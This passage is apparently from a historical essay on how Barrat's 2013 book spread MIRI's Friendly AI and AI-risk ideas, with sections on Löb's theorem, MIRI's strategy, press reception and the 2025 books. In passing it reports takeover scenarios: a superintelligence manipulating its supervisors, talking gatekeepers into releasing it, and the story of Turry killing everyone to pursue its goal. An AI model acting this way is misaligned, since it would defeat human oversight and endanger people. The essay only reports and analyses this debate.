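Barrat's most technical suggestion was Omohundro's "scaffolding", in which a provably safe AI helps build a more powerful one that is also provably safe, which then does the same for the next. Each AI must be able to prove that its successor is safe, and MIRI was then studying a reason this might be impossible. In his review of the book, Muehlhauser worried that it might leave readers feeling hopeless, and he gave four examples of research that people could pursue. One concerned Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

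Suppose an AI changes itself only when it can prove that the change is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same system of proof. Since the AI cannot check every future decision in advance, to approve its successor it has to reason that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem blocks that step, because a system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

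The AI can get around this by giving its successor a weaker system of proof than its own. Each successor then has to do the same, so a chain of a million changes would have to start with a very strong system. MIRI was looking for a way for an AI to trust a successor whose system was as strong as its own. The difficulty is real, but it applies to AIs that rely on formal proof, and nobody had built a powerful AI of that kind.

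### MIRI's own doubts in 2013

MIRI's leaders were not confident of success, although Muehlhauser objected to hopelessness. Yudkowsky told the October meeting that civilization did not seem to be handling Friendly AI on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project decades later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked "from the ground up" with far more concern than any he knew of. Barrat likewise thought that friendliness cannot be added at the end.

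Yudkowsky expected a tenth of the work to go into what he called the meta-utility function, the rule by which an AI arrives at its values, and the rest into making sure the rule kept working while the AI improved itself. Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, with a very different architecture from one designed for safety. So he too expected dangerous AGI to be easier to build than safe AGI, and he differed from Barrat mainly in thinking that readers should hear about the research as well as the odds of success.

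The visitors were more hopeful. Karnofsky thought that researchers would solve the hardest problems more easily later, with better AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might not be enough time by then. Steinhardt and Amodei considered a safe question-answering machine, or oracle, fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky guessed that one without goals would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Amodei also suggested an AI that would explain its output step by step and keep learning from people's feedback on whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky answered "You're doomed, it will manipulate you" to people who thought that human supervision would spare them the basic philosophical problems.

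Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to make transparent. He saw little reason for hope in the field's history, since researchers first look for methods that work and only later try to interpret them. But he misjudged which methods would succeed. He thought opaque neural networks had "lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Barrat had far less technical knowledge, but he had named neural networks as a danger in a book published that same month, although he admitted in 2017 that the speed of their success had surprised people in the field.

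### From research to warning

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", in a post that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". MIRI did change course in 2023, when it turned to policy and public communication, with research as a third and probably lower priority. MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2010 it had promoted Friendly AI partly because it thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce.

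The update also reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of the institute, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then try again. Barrat had told Smithsonian that he did not trust superintelligent humans either.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *AI Superalignment, Superintelligence Book* (Stephen, 2025) quotes The Atlantic's summary of their argument, in which AI keeps improving until it becomes superintelligent or designs something that is. Without careful training, its goals will be incompatible with human life. It will be able to outsmart anyone who tries to stop it, so the only solution is to shut down AI research completely. *Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, adds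 a condition missing from the title, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions, with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agreed, except that he would say everyone "probably" dies.

With that condition, the book does not say that Friendly AI is impossible. It objects that today's developers "grow" their AIs, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* notes. The word fits training better than design. Barrat made much the same complaint in 2013, when MIRI still hoped to develop an alternative. No leading AI company builds its models with the "deep insight" that Yudkowsky asked for in *What I Think, If Not Why*.

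Barrat returned to the subject the same month as Yudkowsky and Soares. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Barrat, 2025) has a chapter on "the alignment problem". In his summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, he again argues that not even the designers can explain what happens inside a generative AI, and asks for strong oversight, regulation and transparency. He also warns that an AI told to eliminate cancer might eliminate people, because "common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated". That example is out of date, since current chatbots can recognize that a patient who asks for a cure does not want to die. This objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's version of the danger, in which the machine understands what people want but has other goals.

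Barrat wrote in 2013 that people would need to give an AI either a very large library of preferred behaviors or an "ironclad" way to deduce what they prefer. Companies now use something in between. They train a model on human writing and then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers, which resembles Amodei's suggestion more than MIRI's program of proofs. The method works well enough to make models useful and mostly obliging, which neither Barrat nor Yudkowsky led readers to expect from black boxes. But it guarantees nothing about a superintelligence. In a clip that WXXI News played to Barrat, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had something that worked at its current scale, but nobody had yet found a way to align "a super powerful system".

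Barrat concluded in 2026 that MIRI had worked on the problem for 20 years and its researchers "haven't gotten anywhere". This is unfair to their mathematics. In 2016, for example, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and MIRI counted it as serious progress on at least two of its open problems. But none of this work has produced a Friendly AI or a way to make current models safe, which is what Barrat meant. He said that he would unplug AI if he were king, and that it was "practically too late" to change course. He still wanted a safe AI project on the scale of Los Alamos, which built the atomic bomb, and an inspection agency to hold everyone back until the project succeeded.

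## How far did the book carry these ideas beyond the rationalist community?

Barrat's warning reached a much wider audience than the names of the people he had learned it from. Several magazines and newspapers told general readers that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, but most left out Yudkowsky, MIRI or both.

The book's publicity set a pattern of discussing AI's dangers without naming Yudkowsky or MIRI. Shortly before publication on October 1, 2013, the science fiction site Tor.com ran Barrat's first chapter, which discusses friendliness and quotes Bostrom but names neither. On September 30, Barrat was a guest on Coast to Coast AM, a late-night radio show better known for UFOs. According to the show's summary, *Promise & Perils of AI*, he predicted self-aware, self-improving computers in the 2020s and feared they would regard people as people regard the animals in zoos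 and at Sea World. The summary includes his general warning and his call for more openness, but does not mention Yudkowsky, MIRI or Friendly AI.

The blog io9 published another excerpt, Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, about I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had written that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. The excerpt reports that after Good's death, his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 but never read out. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. This discovery did not come from Yudkowsky, and it reached readers without his help. A computer science course page at Roanoke College quotes the book on Good.

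### What the reviewers passed on

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote about the book for The New Yorker's website on October 24, in an article that the Oxford Martin School republished. He traced Barrat's central argument to Omohundro and cited Bostrom on values, but mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI. Marcus was skeptical of the excitement about AI, and thought human-level machines were at least twice as far off as Kurzweil did. He also thought the argument had a gap, since Deep Blue played superb chess without showing "the slightest interest in acquiring resources". But he accepted that a machine's goals might change once it could reprogram itself, and concluded that Barrat was right to ask about the risks.

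A Washington Post column of December 18, *Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2013), is good evidence that the book reached beyond the rationalist community. Miller was a political columnist who had come to the subject through Kurzweil, and he wanted President Obama to appoint a commission on AI. But his column did not convey what Yudkowsky meant by "friendly AI". Miller wrote that many AI researchers "simply assume" they will be able to build friendly AI, and that most of them admitted to Barrat, when pressed, that this was wishful thinking. A reader who met the phrase there would take it for the name of a complacent hope, whereas Yudkowsky had used it for a problem that he thought most researchers had not begun to face.

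Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, gave the fullest account of Barrat's subjects. In *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, he quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, named MIRI, and explained that it hoped to control the intelligence explosion by making the first AGI friendly to humans. He also repeated the argument that a superintelligence would talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, but left out the story of the AI-box games. Bailey had already introduced Reason's readers to the institute six years before Barrat's book, however. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported from its second Singularity Summit, attended by about 600 people, and described its chief goal as making sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly.

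Yudkowsky's name also appeared in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), which quoted the sentence about atoms and credited it to him but didn't mention MIRI or Friendly AI. The reviewer, a programmer who had started on punch-card mainframes in the 1960s, still associated the words "artificial intelligence" with the manure he stepped in when crossing Swiss pastures. He finished the book "oddly ambivalent", but found it hard to see why an intelligence explosion would not follow once machines reached the human level. Members of the discussion site MetaFilter were less receptive. The first reply to a link about the book posted on December 7 asked how many years AI had been "only thirty years away", and 28 people marked the joke as a favorite.

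The book reached a military readership in 2016, when the US Air Force's Air and Space Power Journal published Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom. The essay does not mention Yudkowsky, MIRI or the term Friendly AI. Berke described Barrat's AI as "a killing machine" that is either bent on domination or unwittingly wrecks the planet in its search for energy and silicon. Only the second possibility is Yudkowsky's argument, and both he and Barrat had told readers to forget the movie villain bent on domination.

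### Praise from people MIRI knew

MIRI promoted the book to its supporters. In *MIRI's October Newsletter*, Muehlhauser called it the best book yet written on getting good outcomes from smarter-than-human AI. He linked to the Tor.com chapter and two reviews, and asked supporters who read the book to write a quick review on Amazon. He did not ask for favorable reviews, but MIRI's subscribers are likely to approve of a book that admires MIRI, so Amazon ratings from those first weeks would be a poor guide to public opinion.

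Muehlhauser had written one of the two reviews himself. Seth Baum wrote the other, which appeared on Scientific American's guest blog on October 11. The newsletter identified Baum only by his post at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but Baum disclosed in the review that he knew Barrat personally, that Barrat had sent him a free copy in the hope of a review, that the book cited his research, and that he had an unpaid role at MIRI. The review mentions MIRI nowhere else, and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI at all. Baum found the book weak on solutions and was less sure than Barrat that disaster was coming, but he already belonged to what he called the "small circle of scholars and enthusiasts" who had been having this argument.

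The same is true of the individuals who praise the book on the publisher's page. Muehlhauser calls it "a thrilling detective story". Michael Vassar, who had been Barrat's guide to the institute, compares it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the philosopher Huw Price had helped to start a center at Cambridge to study threats to human survival. The fifth, Bill Hibbard, had written a book about superintelligent machines. All five were interested in the subject before Barrat published, so their praise is evidence that specialists liked his explanation of it, but not that he won over anyone new. Marcus and Miller are better evidence of whether he did.

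McCluskey knew Yudkowsky's work well and was less impressed by the book than MIRI's leaders were. He thought Barrat had presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organized but less rigorous way, and had shown too little curiosity about why many experts disagreed. He therefore expected the book to change few minds among people who already had opinions. He guessed that it was written for someone less sophisticated than a person who could write an AGI. He meant this as a criticism, but it is close to how Barrat described his intended readers.

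### Elon Musk, Time and Wait But Why

The publisher exaggerates its best-known endorsement of Barrat's book. On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that people retweeted and favorited the comment thousands of times. *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence to nukes* reproduces a later tweet in which Musk added that "while on the subject of AI risk", Barrat's book was "also worth reading".

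At least three years later, Money's *5 Books About the Future That Tech Billionaire Elon Musk Swears By* collected five titles that Musk had recommended on different occasions, including Barrat's. According to the publisher's blurb, as Open Road Media prints it, Musk named the book "one of five books everyone should read about the future". The "five" probably comes from Money's selection. Musk had recommended the book sincerely, but as an afterthought to recommending Bostrom's.

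After Stephen Hawking told the BBC in late 2014 that AI could end the human race, Time published *5 Very Smart People Who Think Artificial Intelligence Could Bring the Apocalypse*. The five were Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Barrat and Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky is not on the list, and the article doesn't mention MIRI. Barrat's entry uses the chess-playing machine and a sentence from the book that Marcus had also quoted, and Vinge's entry uses another passage from Marcus's review. Time's writer may have been working partly from that review. If so, its omission of Yudkowsky partly explains his absence from the list. The list also turned Barrat from a reporter of other people's fears into an authority, and Penguin Random House's *James Barrat* still gives it as a credential.

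Friendly AI reached a big popular audience by name in early 2015, through Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution* on his blog Wait But Why (Urban, 2015). Urban published the first part on January 22, and people had shared it 22,000 times on social media by the time the second part appeared, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *The AI Revolution*.

Urban certainly used Barrat. In the second part, on Wait But Why, he borrows Barrat's comparison between warning people about AI and the Centers for Disease Control warning them about vampires. He also reports Barrat's survey at Ben Goertzel's annual conference on AGI. Of the respondents, 42 percent expected AGI by 2030, another 25 percent expected it by 2050, and 2 percent said never. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than other researchers to think it is near, so the figures reflect the views of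 enthusiasts. In his reading list, which *Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI)* reproduces, Urban called Barrat's book the best overview and "fun to read", and Bostrom's the most rigorous.

He relied mostly on Bostrom for the argument itself. He named Yudkowsky as the source of coherent extrapolated volition, which he thought was the best attempt yet at a goal for a superintelligence. Bostrom's book also discusses the proposal, so he may have learned of it there rather than from Barrat.

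Urban also loosened the meaning of Friendly AI, defining it as AI that has a positive impact on humanity. In the essay's story, a machine called Turry practices writing a marketing note by hand, becomes superintelligent, and kills everyone to write more notes. Urban says Turry was Friendly at first and became Unfriendly, although its goal never changed. By Yudkowsky's definition, Turry was never Friendly, and neither was his smile-maximizer.

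### Barrat's readers and Bostrom's

Barrat's book came out about nine months before Bostrom's, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014. After that, much of the press attention went to Bostrom. The New Yorker, which had covered Barrat's book in an article on its website, ran a long profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, in November 2015. Bailey reviewed both men for Reason. He had written that Barrat gave even cheerful optimists "much to think about". In *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity*, he concluded that Bostrom had made a strong case for treating human survival after an intelligence explosion as "the essential task of our age". Berke thought Bostrom demanded more of his readers but gave both sides a common vocabulary.

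The newsletter that promoted Barrat also reported that MIRI's production staff were helping to prepare Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for publication. A reader who knew MIRI's ideas in 2015 could therefore have got them from either book.

Journalists could also take these ideas directly from Yudkowsky's own writing. In his magazine column *Apocalypse A.I.*, the science writer Michael Shermer based his account of how an AI catastrophe might unfold on a chapter Yudkowsky had written for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Shermer opened with Musk's tweet about Bostrom and did not include the one about Barrat.

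Barrat did little to redirect attention to MIRI. In a HuffPost article written after Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak had also raised alarms about AI, he relied on Hawking, Omohundro, Good and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor the institute. Famous scientists and businessmen were probably more persuasive to that audience than a small nonprofit, but the choice meant that the book's ideas again reached the public without Yudkowsky's name.

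Before reading Barrat, one of the authors who recommend him on the book site Shepherd had thought the future "bright and sunny", partly because of Kurzweil. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who posted Urban's essay named Bostrom's book as its ideal companion, but a commenter preferred Barrat's because it was more accessible. One would expect readers like these to choose a journalist's book over a philosopher's, but there are too few of them to measure how far Barrat's book reached.

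Readers can also misremember where they found an idea. In March 2017 a Goodreads reviewer called Erik wrote that Wait But Why had led him to Barrat, whom he chose as the pessimist in a small course of reading about AI. He then credited Barrat's book with Urban's story of Turry, a machine that exterminates humanity to produce business letters in realistic handwriting. He also took Yudkowsky's argument about atoms literally, and objected that the rocks of the Earth's crust hold vastly more carbon than living things do. This is true, but the argument does not depend on carbon.

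About 3,900 people have rated the book on Goodreads, with an average of 3.7 stars out of 5, and 479 have reviewed it. The ratings don't measure sales, but they show that the book reached readers outside the people MIRI knew. Some of those readers found it too long. One wrote in 2023 that it should have been a 25-page essay and advised others to read only the introduction and the first chapter, which would mean skipping the chapters about MIRI.

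### The 2023 edition and the two books of 2025

A second edition with a new preface came out in 2023. Barrat was glad that over the previous ten years many researchers had come to share his alarm, but he said he was frightened because companies were releasing powerful systems based on large language models to the public with little control.

Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both went on sale on September 16, 2025. Kevin Canfield had reviewed them together in the San Francisco Chronicle on September 2, under a headline that began with Yudkowsky and Soares's line "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller. Barrat's has about 150 ratings on Goodreads, although it has been out for far less time than his first book.

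This time the coverage did mention MIRI by name. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who thought the book "frightens more than it convinces", quoted Soares's fear that his friends' children would never grow up and identified him as the institute's leader. Barrat had taken the remark from an article in The Guardian, so it had already appeared in a national newspaper. Marcus, who had found a flaw in Barrat's argument in 2013, endorsed the new book. He wrote that Barrat was right and "we are not prepared", though he still thought AGI might be decades away.
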